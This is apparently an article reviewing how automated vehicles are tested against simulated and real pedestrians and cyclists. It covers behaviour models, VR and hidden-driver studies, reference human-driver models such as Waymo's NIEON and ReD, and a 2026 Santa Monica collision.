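Wang and colleagues tested how much the pedestrian model matters. They paired two pedestrian models, COMMOTIONS and CARLA's default walker, with each of two car controllers, CARLA's built-in one and the full Autoware system. The car approached at 30 km/h. They ran each pairing 20 times at each of four times to arrival (TTAs) between 6 and 18 seconds, for a total of 320 runs. For the COMMOTIONS runs, they drew five simulated individuals at random for each TTA, and each made four attempts.

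The COMMOTIONS pedestrians crossed ahead of the car in about 10 percent of runs when it was 6 seconds away and in nearly 100 percent when it was 18 seconds away. These times are longer than in most studies of gap acceptance because the pedestrians started 2 m back from the kerb. Pedestrians run by CARLA's default controller showed no clear trend. They often crossed first even when the car was 6 seconds away, and it had to brake abruptly in more than 80 percent of those runs. With the COMMOTIONS pedestrians, the car braked abruptly in less than 20 percent of runs, however far away it was at the start.

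Cars repeatedly hit the default walker, mostly at 10 and 14 seconds, but never hit a COMMOTIONS pedestrian. By the rule of three, 160 runs without a collision are still compatible with a collision rate of nearly 2 percent. CARLA can also place its own walker only at preset points, so the two kinds of pedestrian did not start from exactly the same spot, which made the comparison slightly uneven.

The acceptance pattern makes COMMOTIONS the more believable pedestrian model, but the lack of collisions is harder to interpret because a simulated pedestrian who is very good at avoiding them can hide a car's faults. The team therefore searched for the individuals and timings that produced close calls, and used them to tune CARLA's controller.

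The researchers adjusted only the distance at which the car begins an emergency stop, between 4 and 25 m. A setting was acceptable if every encounter in the tuning set had a post-encroachment time (PET) of at least 1.5 seconds and no abrupt braking. They chose the acceptable setting that lost the least time. Tuning on the eight close calls they had found cut abrupt braking from 83 to 17 percent of runs, compared with 38 percent after tuning on an exaggerated jaywalker.

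This is only modest evidence for tuning on plausible close calls. The whole experiment was simulated, and the team reused the eight close calls for scoring. All the pedestrians used for scoring came from COMMOTIONS, which favoured the cars tuned on it over the one tuned on the jaywalker. CARLA's controller doesn't normally slow down to give way, so a better one might have gained less from tuning. No version lost more than 0.25 seconds on average, so the abrupt braking is the more important difference.

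### Should simulated pedestrians try to get hit?

The jaywalker in this experiment is an adversarial agent, a simulated road user designed to create difficult situations for the car. A more extreme design, called the "suicidal pedestrian", learns to collide with the car.

Wang and colleagues object that adversarial agents often behave unrealistically and that developers who tune a car against them will make the car too cautious. These agents can also cause collisions that no car could have avoided, which waste engineers' time.

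However, a model of plausible people contains only the behaviour its designers considered plausible. Uber's software did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, and the crash in Tempe showed how dangerous that omission can be. Real people also do strange things. More than a quarter of the pedestrians killed in the United States in 2024 were over the usual alcohol limit for driving, and a drunk person may well freeze or turn back in the road, as the jaywalker does. An adversarial agent can expose a fault without anyone predicting the behaviour that triggers it.

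Much of this dispute goes away if developers use the two kinds of agent for different jobs. Wang and colleagues' experiment is evidence against tuning a car on an exaggerated jaywalker, but it doesn't show that testing with one is a bad way to find faults. Developers can search for faults with adversarial agents, then check whether a person might behave that way and whether any car could have responded safely. To choose how early a car should brake, or to estimate its crash rate, they need simulated pedestrians that behave strangely about as often as real ones do. Nobody has good data on how often that is, so deciding whether a behaviour is rare or unrealistic remains partly a matter of judgement.

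### Why cyclists need their own models

Simulators often treat a cyclist as a small, slow car. *Cycling safety assessment in microscopic traffic simulation* (Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 42 studies that used simulated traffic to assess cycling safety. Two thirds used VISSIM or SUMO, traffic simulators that organise movement mainly by lane. Only six of the 42 calibrated their models against safety data, and only three validated them.

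Real cyclists don't keep to lanes as cars do. They may turn left in one movement or in two stages, ride against the traffic, or use the pavement. When overtaking a slower cyclist, they may swing out by a metre for a few seconds. A car coming up behind has to allow for that, and a simulation can't test whether it does if the simulated cyclists stay on a fixed line.

Some newer models deal with parts of this problem. *A movement and interaction model for cyclists and other non-lane-based road users* (Kaths, 2023) adapts the social-force approach by treating changes of speed and direction separately, and fits the model to cyclists at four junctions in Munich. *Enhancing Car-Following Models with Bike Dynamics for Improved Traffic Simulation* (2025) presents a new model of how bicycles follow other traffic, rather than adjusting the settings of a car model, and applies it to whole cycle routes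 in Berlin.

Cyclists also have to balance. To turn left, a rider first steers briefly to the right, which makes the bicycle lean left, and then steers into the turn. Most traffic models leave this out and represent the cyclist as a point that turns smoothly towards its new direction:

rate of turning = k × (desired direction − present direction)

Konrad, Happee and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic Control Behavior of the Balancing Rider for Cycling Safety*, tested whether it matters that a cyclist is modelled as a simple point. Ten people rode at 8 to 14 km/h towards a row of five lights and changed direction whenever a different light came on. The researchers used the results to fit a model that includes lean, steering and the rider's corrections. The point model could not reproduce the riders' initial swing in the opposite direction or their tendency to turn too far, and its path was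 sometimes wrong by metres.

When the two models simulated a cyclist avoiding an obstacle, their times to collision differed by more than 0.4 seconds, which could easily change the result of a test. The riders in the experiment rode slowly with no traffic around them, so the experiment provides good evidence about steering but little about how cyclists behave near cars. The riders also steered very differently from one another, which suggests that a simulator needs a range of riders.

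A simulated cyclist that is only a moving point also cannot signal or show whether it is pedalling. Real cyclists signal with an arm, if at all, and drivers also look for less formal cues. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* (2023) mentions pedalling and eye contact as cues that affect whether cyclists and drivers interact safely. For example, a cyclist who stops pedalling may be about to give way. The doctoral thesis *Computational models for safe interactions between automated vehicles and cyclists* (2025) includes non-verbal communication and glances in its models of junctions without traffic lights.

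Progress in simulating cyclists is slower than for pedestrians, partly because there is less research to build on. *Naturalistic yielding behavior of drivers at an unsignalized intersection* reports many studies of pedestrians and vehicles but only a limited number of cyclists and vehicles.

### How researchers score realism

The most direct check is to compare simulated behaviour with data not used to build the model. Tian and colleagues held back two of their 12 combinations of speed and gap, then predicted when people would start to cross in those two. The predicted share of people who had set off by any given moment differed from the actual share by at most 5 percentage points for one combination and 6 for the other. A version that assumed a bell curve for the starting times was off by up to 9 and 10 points. However, the test data came from the same participants and the same virtual road,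 so the comparison does not show how well the model would work in a new place.

Researchers can also check whether a model shows known patterns of behaviour. Wang, Ebel and colleagues chose ten, including hesitation, turning back and crossing lane by lane in heavy traffic. They report that their own model shows all ten and CARLA's default walker shows three, but they did not compare COMMOTIONS. They mostly checked the direction of an effect, which is much easier to get right than its size. One of their patterns is that people accept shorter gaps after a long wait, but the studies in Tehran and India contradict this.

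Another method is to show people clips of real and simulated movement and ask which is which. If the viewers are right only half the time, they cannot tell the difference. Viewers are good at noticing movement that looks odd, such as a pedestrian sliding sideways, but they can't see whether simulated pedestrians accept short gaps in traffic too often, because that only becomes apparent over many encounters.

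Shared benchmarks let researchers compare models on the same recordings. In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which began in 2023, each model receives about a second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times. The score depends on how probable the real outcome is, given the spread of simulated speeds, distances and collisions. This rewards realistic variety in the simulations, which scoring by average error would not. But the benchmark combines many measures into one score, and most road users in the recordings are vehicles, so a model could rank highly even if it simulated cyclists poorly.

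Testers learn most about ordinary behaviour from all of these methods, because that is what most of the data contain. A model could match 999 crossings out of 1,000 and still be wrong about the one where someone runs into the road, which is the most important case in a safety test.

### What the models leave out

Many models simulate each pedestrian as if nobody else were crossing. Real people often cross in groups, but studies have found conflicting effects on their willingness to cross. At the crossing in Tehran, people in a group had 45 percent lower odds of accepting a gap. The Indian study and the one from the other Iranian city, both listed in *Wait or cross?*, found that people in groups were more willing to cross. Perhaps some groups wait for their slowest member while others feel safer together.

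Children are largely missing from the data. The participants in the first experiment used for COMMOTIONS were 19 to 36 years old. According to older research cited by Mansour Khaki and Mohammadnazar, children are bad at judging speed and go by how close the nearest vehicle is. Such a child may think a car 40 m away is equally safe at 30 km/h and 56 km/h, although it would arrive in 4.8 seconds at the lower speed and 2.6 seconds at the higher one. Making an adult model smaller and slower would not reproduce this mistake.

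Wang and colleagues acknowledge that COMMOTIONS also leaves out eye contact and cultural norms. Local custom can change how people cross. In Tehran, more than 80 percent of pedestrians stepped into the first lane before the others were clear, and drivers gave way 20 percent of the time. A model fitted to people crossing a single lane in Britain would not include this behaviour. Wang, Ebel and colleagues retrained their simulated pedestrian in slower, lighter traffic with more drivers giving way, and it then walked more steadily and ran less. A model can thus adapt to different conditions, but the researchers invented those conditions and did not compare the result with any real city.

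People may also change their behaviour as they get used to AVs. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, an experiment with 36 participants, the odds of deciding to cross were 7.6 times as high when the vehicle was autonomous. For a typical participant, that raises the probability of crossing from about 26 to 73 percent. Participants were also more likely to cross when they saw someone else walk across, and less likely when police were present. Konrad, Dabiri and colleagues note that cyclists' reactions to AVs range from extra caution to taking advantage of them.

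COMMOTIONS could represent this change as a higher estimated chance that the car will give way. In the earlier example, raising that chance from 60 to 80 percent made the pedestrian step out. But the right figure will depend on how AVs behave and how long people have lived with them, so researchers can't estimate it from data collected before AVs arrive in a city.

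## How can a real person take part without being put in danger?

Modelled pedestrians and cyclists can only do what their models allow, so some testers use a real person. They keep the person and the vehicle physically apart and let them meet in a shared virtual scene. For example, a woman in a laboratory steps off a virtual kerb, the vehicle brakes for her avatar, and she sees it slow down and decides whether to walk on. If the vehicle fails to brake, nobody gets hurt. Testers can therefore stage near misses that would be too dangerous for a volunteer on a track, and still record a real person's hesitation and mistakes.

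### Ways to bring a person in

Pedestrians usually take part by wearing a virtual-reality (VR) headset. *Simulation for All* (Azimi and Tavakoli, 2025) compares headsets with projection rooms, which display the street on the walls and floor. A projection room needs no headset but costs far more. People wearing headsets usually walk across a real floor, so the size of the room limits the width of the simulated street. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (2020) avoided that limit with a treadmill that lets people walk in any direction.

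Cyclists ride a real bicycle fixed to a trainer while watching a screen or wearing a headset. Azimi and Tavakoli point out that most of these simulators don't fully reproduce electric bicycles, which accelerate differently.

In many simulators, one real person meets computer-controlled traffic. Linked simulators put more than one person, usually two, into the same scene. *Studying the Interaction between Vulnerable Road Users and Automated Vehicle* (Xu, 2025) linked a pedestrian and a cyclist. *CARLAverse* (Rebling, Nenninger and Kriesten, 2026) describes a system for drivers, cyclists and pedestrians who may be in different cities. Each participant's own computer calculates how their car or bicycle moves, so the steering wheel or pedals respond without waiting for the network. The other participants' movements still have to cross the network, so they arrive slightly late.

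A real vehicle can also take part, either held in place on a test bench or driving on empty ground. In an augmented-reality track test, the car drives on a real track and software adds virtual road users. Drechsler, Sharma and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Vehicle-in-the-Loop* (2022) by connecting a test vehicle on an empty track to the CARLA simulator. Shuo Feng and colleagues used the same idea in their test among virtual vehicles. Adding a virtual pedestrian to the car's list of detected objects is easier than adding one to its live camera, lidar and radar signals, but it leaves the car's detection untested.

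| Set-up | Person | Vehicle | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headset, projection room or cycling simulator | Real | Simulated | Real sensors and brakes |
| Linked simulators | Several real people | Simulated | Real sensors and brakes |
| Vehicle on a test bench | Real, in a simulator | Real, held in place | Tyre grip |
| Vehicle on empty ground | Real but elsewhere, or simulated | Real and moving | Real sensor readings of the person |
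| Augmented-reality track test | Usually simulated | Real and moving | Real sensor readings of the person |
| Hidden driver | Real and present | Real, with a human driving | The driving software |

### A cyclist and a shuttle bus in Berlin

In *Evaluating Interactions between Automated Vehicles and Cyclists*, Kaiser, Groß and colleagues (2025) connected a real cyclist to a real automated shuttle bus at the Technical University of Berlin. The shuttle stands on a test bench, where electric motors apply resistance to each wheel and another device pushes back against the steering, so it can accelerate, brake and turn while staying in place. The cyclist rides on a trainer mounted on a platform that tilts up to 7 degrees to either side.

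The two affect each other in a continuous loop:

1. The cyclist steers, leans, brakes, pedals or raises an arm, and sensors on the bicycle and the cyclist's wrists record it.
2. A computer moves a virtual cyclist to match.
3. A screen in front of the shuttle's camera shows the virtual cyclist from the shuttle's position in the virtual scene.
4. The shuttle's software finds the cyclist in the camera image and operates the real motor, brakes and steering.
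5. The computer moves a virtual shuttle to match the real one's wheels and steering.
6. The cyclist sees the virtual shuttle on another screen and can respond to it.

The shuttle ran a simple program to follow a cyclist. When the cyclist raised a hand above head height, the shuttle started moving, keeping a fixed distance and steering towards the cyclist's current position. The same gesture stopped it.

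To test whether the rig reproduces real driving, the team ran three manoeuvres both on the rig and on a proving ground, where the shuttle followed a cyclist on an ordinary bicycle. The cyclist rode straight ahead with one stop, rode two and a quarter laps of a circle with a radius of 16.5 m, and made a double lane change. The cyclist did each manoeuvre twice in each place, for a total of 12 runs, at walking pace (about 4.5 km/h).

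The shuttle took similar paths in both places when the cyclist rode at similar speeds. On the circle, it cut further inside when the cyclist went faster, because it steered towards the cyclist's current position instead of following the cyclist's path. In the lane changes, its sideways position varied, probably because the time between the cyclist's gesture and setting off varied. The team had set up the straight run wrongly on the rig, so the cyclist covered a shorter distance there and only the first part of each stretch can be compared.

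Kaiser and colleagues conclude that the virtual set-up is valid for realistic interaction studies, but 12 runs are too few to support that conclusion. They compared plotted paths without calculating an average error, and two runs per manoeuvre are too few to separate the rig's errors from ordinary variation. The shuttle only had to follow the cyclist and never had to avoid one. The experiment is good evidence that a real vehicle can detect a projected cyclist and respond steadily at low speed. It provides no evidence about emergency braking, or about vehicles that rely on lidar or radar, because those sensors can't get useful measurements from a picture on a screen.

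### What a fifth of a second does

The team filmed the rig at 240 frames per second to measure how long each of the cyclist's actions took to show up in the image for the shuttle's camera. They measured each delay ten times. The last two columns show how far a cyclist would ride during the average delay.

| Cyclist's action | Average delay | At 4.5 km/h | At 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving an arm | 0.14 s | 0.17 m | 0.77 m |
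| Braking, front | 0.20 s | 0.25 m | 1.10 m |
| Braking, rear | 0.21 s | 0.26 m | 1.17 m |
| Steering | 0.225 s | 0.28 m | 1.25 m |
| Leaning | 0.24 s | 0.30 m | 1.35 m |
| Pedalling harder while moving | 1.35 s | 1.7 m | 7.5 m |

The steering delay hardly matters at the walking pace of the experiment, but at 20 km/h, an ordinary cycling speed, a cyclist who swerves would ride 1.25 m before the shuttle's camera could register the handlebars turning.

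Such a delay makes a vehicle look slower to react than it is. In the earlier example, a car travelling at 50 km/h with a half-second delay was still moving at about 11 km/h when it hit a pedestrian who had stepped out 20 m ahead. If a rig added 0.2 seconds, the impact speed would be about 25 km/h. Testers could correct for a constant delay, but the delay for leaning ranged from 0.13 to 0.35 seconds.

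The pedalling delay comes mainly from the commercial bike trainer. Kaiser and colleagues expect it to have little effect on how real the ride feels, because pedalling changes speed only gradually. That is reasonable for steady riding, but not for a cyclist setting off at a junction, when the average delay was 1.49 seconds. A cyclist who accelerates at 0.5 m/s² covers 2.25 m in the first three seconds, but the virtual cyclist would have covered only about 0.6 m. In an AV test, the virtual cyclist would therefore enter the vehicle's path later than the real cyclist's pedalling should have produced.

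The virtual cyclist's legs also move according to the bicycle's speed, whether or not the real cyclist is pedalling. A cyclist who stops pedalling to give way would therefore appear to keep pedalling, which removes one of the informal cues that drivers use. These faults look fixable, and the measurements show what to fix. The team did not measure the delay in the other direction, from the shuttle's movement to the cyclist's screen.

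### A real car in an empty car park

A test bench can't reproduce tyres gripping a road. In *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Autonomous Driving System Development, Evaluation and Demonstration*, Cao, Chen and colleagues (2023) at Ohio State University let a real car drive around an empty car park while its computers receive sensor data from a virtual street. A safety driver sits at the wheel, and the car stops automatically if it reaches the edge of the permitted area.

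The method depends on keeping real and virtual positions in step. Satellite positioning tracks the real car, and software shifts and rotates its position to fit the virtual map:

X = X₀ + (x − x₀)·cos θ − (y − y₀)·sin θ

Y = Y₀ + (x − x₀)·sin θ + (y − y₀)·cos θ

- (x, y) is the car's present position in the car park, and (x₀, y₀) is where it started.
- (X, Y) is its present position in the virtual street, and (X₀, Y₀) is its starting point there.
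- θ is the angle between the two maps.

A pedestrian elsewhere carries a phone that reports their position and direction. The software converts these in the same way but with a different starting point, so a driver and a pedestrian who are physically 100 m apart can be on a collision course in the virtual street.

In the 2023 experiments, the phone also gave the car its only warning. The software works out where the two paths cross and draws a 6 m square around that point. It then calculates how long the car and the pedestrian will each take to reach the square. If the two times differ by less than 1.5 seconds, the car brakes:

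| Car's time to the square | Braking |
|---|---|
| More than 2.3 s | Light |
| 1.5 to 2.3 s | Moderate |
| Less than 1.5 s | Maximum |

In the main scenario, a parked vehicle hid the pedestrian. In a run without the phone link, the car didn't slow down and hit the running pedestrian. With the link, it braked as hard as it could and stopped in time. It needed to brake only lightly for a slow walker, and moderately for a runner who set off while the car was farther away. It also stopped for a hidden pedestrian while turning right.

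Cao and colleagues chose these few runs to demonstrate the method, so the runs don't show how often it would fail. The result also depends on the phone's accuracy. A position error of 3 m, which is common for a phone, equals about two seconds of walking and could hide a real conflict or create a false one. The car's cameras and lidar weren't used to find the pedestrian, so the runs provide evidence about phone warnings but not about detection by those sensors.

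Chen and colleagues, from the same laboratory, trained a neural network to brake for two pedestrians walking back and forth on a crosswalk. The simulated car started at 15 m/s and stopped before the crosswalk, both in a pure simulation and with the real control computer connected. In the test with the real car, a person drove, and the researchers checked only whether the virtual car's position followed the real one's. The two paths matched closely.

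The laboratory's later report, *Vehicle-in-Virtual-Environment (VVE) Method for Developing and Evaluating VRU Safety* (Chen, Cao and colleagues, 2025), adds a test in which the real car drove itself. Software planned a lane change around a virtual cyclist in the car's lane, and the car followed the plan with small errors, which the researchers attribute partly to satellite positioning without a correction signal. They also recreated five common types of cyclist crash in CARLA, including cyclists riding out in the middle of a block and drivers turning left, but the test with the real car corresponds only to overtaking.

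The researchers did not try the braking network on the real car, because the test area was too small and the network had no fixed safety rules. They also haven't yet analysed how delays affect the method. So the laboratory can put a real car into a virtual street, but it hasn't yet shown how a complete AV would handle a surprise there.

The laboratory also lists headsets for participants as future work. Unlike the Berlin cyclist, who could see the shuttle, a pedestrian without a headset can't see the virtual car. The pedestrian's movements are real, but they can't include hesitating or jumping back in response to the car.

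### Do people behave the same when they cannot be hurt?

Participants who can see the vehicle still know it can't hurt them. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle--Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that people in VR walk at realistic speeds and mostly react as they do in real life, but are more inclined to take risks.

A direct comparison of real and virtual crossings found the opposite. Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024), in *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, had 18 people cross in front of a real AV on a Spanish university campus, and recreated the crosswalk and the car in VR. The car approached at 30 km/h and stopped, braking either gently at 0.9 m/s² or harder at 1.8 m/s². In half of the crossings, a light on the front turned from red to green to show that the car had detected the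 pedestrian.

When the light was off, people in VR waited until the car was closer before deciding to cross than people on the real crosswalk did, and felt less safe. With the light on, there was no clear difference in how close the car was or how safe people felt. In all conditions, people in VR looked at the car for longer and walked a little more slowly. When the car braked gently with the light on, they took 2.5 strides in the four seconds around their decision, compared with 3.3 on the real crosswalk.

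The light also influenced people more in VR than on the real street, where they relied more on how the car braked. A company that tested such a light only in VR could therefore overestimate its value.

Martín Serrano and colleagues combined several measures and calculated that, with the light off, they could be over 99 percent certain that people were more cautious in VR. This figure is probably too high because they used a formula that treats the measures as independent, and someone who watches an approaching car for longer will also decide when it is closer. The difference in distance is clear on its own, though, so the basic finding doesn't depend on the combined figure.

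It is less clear that VR in general makes people cautious. Half of the participants had never used a headset, and another third had tried one only once. The picture refreshed only 15 to 20 times a second, which may have made the car's speed harder to judge. Regular users with better equipment might behave differently.

The real crossings weren't entirely natural either, because participants knew they were in an experiment and the car had a backup driver and a supervisor with an emergency stop. From 30 km/h, gentle braking has to begin about 39 m before the crosswalk. If the car had failed to brake at that point, the backup driver would have had about three seconds to notice, assuming they then took one second to react and braked hard. With the harder setting, braking began about 19 m away, which would have left only 0.7 seconds to notice.

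Other comparisons found little difference between real and virtual settings. *Decoding pedestrian and automated vehicle interactions using immersive virtual reality* (2020) cites work by Bhagavathula and colleagues, who found no significant difference in people's intention to cross or in how they perceived risk and distance. If the sample is small, such results can be weak evidence that the settings are equivalent. With 18 people tested in both settings, researchers have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations, but they could easily miss a smaller one that still matters for safety.

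Part of the disagreement may come from how people perceive distance and speed in a headset. *Advancing VR Simulators for Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions* (2024) describes a study in which people on real streets judged a gap mainly by the time until the car arrived, while people in VR relied more on its distance. People who go by distance, as children often do, leave themselves less time to cross when the car is faster. Tian and colleagues fitted their gap-acceptance model to choices made in VR, so the headset may partly explain the willingness to cross in front of faster cars.

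According to the same source, people estimate vehicle speeds as higher in VR than in the real world, which should make them more careful. The two errors may partly cancel out at some speeds but not at others, so a rig that gives realistic behaviour at 30 km/h may not at 50 km/h.

Rebling and colleagues warn that a lag between a person's movement and the simulator's response can cause nausea, disturb coordination and spoil the data. Participants who feel sick may stop early, leaving results only from people who tolerate the equipment.

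The samples are narrow. Participants in the Spanish study were 24 to 62 years old and had normal mobility, and 44 percent had already encountered an AV. The study provides no information about children, people over 62 or wheelchair users.

In mild encounters, researchers can measure how people's behaviour in VR differs from their real behaviour and correct for the difference. They can't do this for dangerous encounters, because nobody may stage those with a real vehicle. A pedestrian who is slightly more cautious in VR than in real life when a car brakes gently may be far bolder than in real life, or may freeze, when the car doesn't brake at all. VR is therefore more reliable for finding out what people might do in an emergency than for estimating how often they would do it.

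### Real cars with a hidden driver

Researchers can avoid headsets by hiding the driver of a real car, so that pedestrians and cyclists think it is driving itself. *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (2024) lists disguises such as tinted windscreens, mirror film and dummy steering wheels. The most common is a costume that makes the driver look like an empty seat. In that study, cyclists met the car four times per session, twice with the driver in costume. In the second session, they called out as soon as they could tell whether the car had a driver.

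People in these studies see a real car at a real distance, but the car could hit them, so researchers usually keep it slow. For *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), researchers used a closed car park in Japan, where drivers normally sit on the right. They hid the driver of a left-hand-drive car behind mirror film and put a dummy steering wheel on the right. The car averaged about 4 km/h and never exceeded 8 km/h, from which it could stop within 3 m even after a one-second delay. People's choices in front of such a slow car are a poor guide to what they would do if it were travelling at 50 km/h.

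Findings on how people treat driverless cars also conflict. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* cites a hidden-driver study in which pedestrians felt less comfortable crossing in front of what appeared to be a driverless car. In *Deviant Behavior of Pedestrians*, participants were much more willing to cross when the vehicle was autonomous. The difference may depend on whether people trust the technology.

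The main weakness of using a hidden driver to test an AV is that a person is driving. *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) points out that participants never experience how an actual AV behaves. A hidden driver may slow down when a pedestrian hesitates, while an AV might keep its speed or brake sharply, and the pedestrian's next move would depend on how the vehicle responded.

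*Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) describes a field study with a car that drove itself. A backup driver sat hidden behind the sun visor and did not intervene in any of the experiments. The researchers criticise an earlier hidden-driver study in which the pedestrian never crossed in front of the car and so faced no risk. Their approach combines a real person, car and driving software, but only in encounters gentle enough for the backup driver to prevent a collision if the software fails.

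## How is the vehicle's response compared with a human driver's?

When a person appears in front of a moving vehicle, it may be too late for any driver to avoid a collision. In the standard track test with a hidden child, a car at 60 km/h sometimes cannot stop in time even if it brakes the moment the child comes into view. If passing required zero collisions, every vehicle would fail such a case, and testers could not tell a good response from a poor one.

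Many testers compare the vehicle with a reference driver model, a mathematical model of how an attentive human driver would respond. They put the modelled driver into the same encounter and check whether it would have avoided the pedestrian or cyclist, or hit them at a lower speed. Crash rates of human drivers are of little use for this comparison because they describe whole fleets and include drivers who were drunk or looking at a phone.

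### What the modelled driver does

The result depends mainly on when the modelled driver responds, how hard it brakes and how fast it was going. If a person appears at a distance d, the impact speed u follows from

u² = v² − 2a(d − v·t)

where v is the approach speed, t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. If the right-hand side is zero or less, the car stops in time.

In the earlier example of a pedestrian 20 m ahead of a car at 50 km/h, cutting the driver's delay from 1 second to 0.5 seconds reduced the impact speed from 37 to 11 km/h. An automated car that hit the pedestrian at 25 km/h would pass if compared with the slower driver but fail if compared with the quicker one, so the choice of delay largely determines which cars pass.

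The modelled driver's approach speed is just as important, but testers often copy it from the vehicle under test. The comparison then leaves out the possibility that a cautious person might slow down before the danger appears.

The United Nations' 2021 regulation on automated lane-keeping systems includes a reference driver, based on the standard of a "competent and careful" human driver. *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), a survey of such models, says that a model has to perceive risk in time to count as careful. But the UN wrote the regulation for motorway-type roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, and its modelled driver responds to other vehicles, for example when one cuts in. That model is therefore a poor guide to how a driver should respond to a child on a city street.

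### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo calls its best-known reference driver NIEON, for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict". *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts* (Engström, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains how the timing of its responses is determined.

Older models used a fixed reaction time for drivers, such as 1.5 seconds for a complete surprise. But in experiments where a car ahead brakes, average response times range from 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and the gap between the two cars explains most of the difference. It is also unclear when to start measuring reaction time, because a driver who sees brake lights come on ahead at a red light was expecting them and has no reason to react sharply.

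Engström and colleagues start the clock at the first surprising evidence and stop it when the driver begins to brake or steer. They also mark the point at which the danger has become clear. For a car ahead, this is when its image grows by 0.05 radians per second, which happens at about 19 m if the car is 1.8 m wide and the gap is closing at 10 m/s. The time between the first surprise and this point is the ramp-up time. They then fit a straight line:

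response time = intercept + slope × ramp-up time

The researchers used 36 crashes and near-crashes from a large American study that recorded more than 3,000 people's everyday driving. In each, a driver came up behind another vehicle, and none involved a pedestrian or cyclist. The researchers think the method would be straightforward to extend to other conflicts, but a good fit for rear-end conflicts is only indirect evidence about how people respond to a child running into the road.

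When a child emerges from behind an SUV, the evidence arrives almost all at once, so the ramp-up time is close to zero and the predicted response time is close to the intercept. Waymo chooses the intercept and, according to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), uses a smaller one for pedestrians and cyclists than for vehicles. This is roughly like comparing its car with a quicker group of drivers. It makes the test stricter, but it also shows that the response time expected of "an attentive driver" is partly a matter of choice.

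Waymo's software passes if it does at least as well as the modelled driver on both collisions and serious-injury events, for pedestrians and cyclists together and within each group of similar scenarios. For an adult pedestrian or a cyclist, a collision counts as a serious-injury event if the estimated risk of serious injury is at least 10 percent. For a child, the threshold is lower, at 1.5 percent, because the injury curves Waymo used did not account for age.

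Waymo concentrates on scenarios that the modelled driver sometimes fails, since it learns little from those that are very easy or impossible for both the modelled driver and the software. The test compares totals across a group of scenarios, so the software can pass even if it hits someone the modelled driver would have avoided, provided it does better in other scenarios in the group.

Waymo's *Benchmarking AV Safety* compares the company's software with the NIEON model of a human driver, using reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. In simulations where a conflict had already begun, NIEON avoided 62.5 percent of the crashes and the software avoided 75 percent. Both figures are exact eighths, which suggests a small number of crashes. In the earlier study of the same crashes, the software prevented more than half of the avoidable ones without an urgent manoeuvre, for example by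 slowing early to let another car turn. Waymo counts this anticipation in its software's favour, but the comparison with NIEON does not test whether a careful human would also have anticipated the danger.

### The 2026 model

A newer model covers the whole evasive manoeuvre, including steering. Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) published it in *Nature Communications* under the title *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers*. Three of the seven researchers are at Delft University of Technology and four are at Waymo. Waymo (2026) calls the model ReD, short for Reference Driver, and uses it to assess how well its cars avoid crashes.

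Active inference is a theory from neuroscience in which people act so as to keep surprise low. In the model, this works as follows:

1. The modelled driver estimates the other vehicle's position and speed from the size of its image and how quickly the image grows. Growth below a threshold goes unnoticed.
2. It imagines many possible paths for the other vehicle. It favours paths that obey the traffic rules, unless the vehicle has already begun to break them.
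3. It scores its present plan. Collisions count heavily against a plan, but so do leaving the lane, losing speed and braking harshly.
4. A poor score counts as surprise, which adds up over time.
5. When the total reaches a threshold, the driver compares a limited number of new plans for braking and steering, and switches to the best one it finds.

The researchers adjusted 13 of the model's settings by hand to match human behaviour in two kinds of conflict, then tested the model on a third kind without changing those settings.

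| Conflict | Human data | Used for |
|---|---|---|
| The car ahead brakes suddenly | Published response times, and recorded braking from the United States and Africa | Tuning |
| An oncoming car enters the driver's lane | British driving simulator, 21 or 22 runs for each of three variants | Tuning |
| A car turns into the driver's lane without giving way | Canadian driving simulator, 26 drivers for each of two variants | Testing |

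In the third conflict, the model's median response times were generally within 0.2 seconds of people's. The model also tends to crash where people do. When an oncoming car headed straight for it, it crashed in 82 percent of runs, which fell to 52 percent when the researchers let it compare ten times as many plans. Limited planning makes the model drive more like a person, as a benchmark of human driving should, but it also means a vehicle can outperform the model and still crash often.

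In another experiment, the researchers removed the modelled driver's expectation that others will follow the rules. It then responded sooner and avoided nearly every crash in the Canadian conflict, but it was unrealistically cautious in ordinary traffic. A driver passing a school at drop-off time has good reason to expect some rule-breaking, though nobody has fitted the model to what drivers expect there.

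Waymo says ReD can model "proactive avoidance", in which a competent driver anticipates a risk and stays out of the conflict. The published tests are weak evidence for this, because all three conflicts begin when another vehicle does something unexpected. Schumann and colleagues write that the model still needs a way to represent how drivers notice sideways movement, such as a pedestrian stepping into the street. It also needs a fuller treatment of people hidden behind other objects, and both gaps apply when a child runs out from between two cars.

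### The collision in Santa Monica

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the preliminary facts.

At about 8:30 a.m., the car had dropped off a passenger in front of the school and turned left onto 24th Street with nobody on board. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road, passing between the front of that vehicle and a large SUV. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

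The speed limit at that point was 25 mph (40 km/h). A 15 mph (24 km/h) zone had ended about 40 feet (12 m) earlier.

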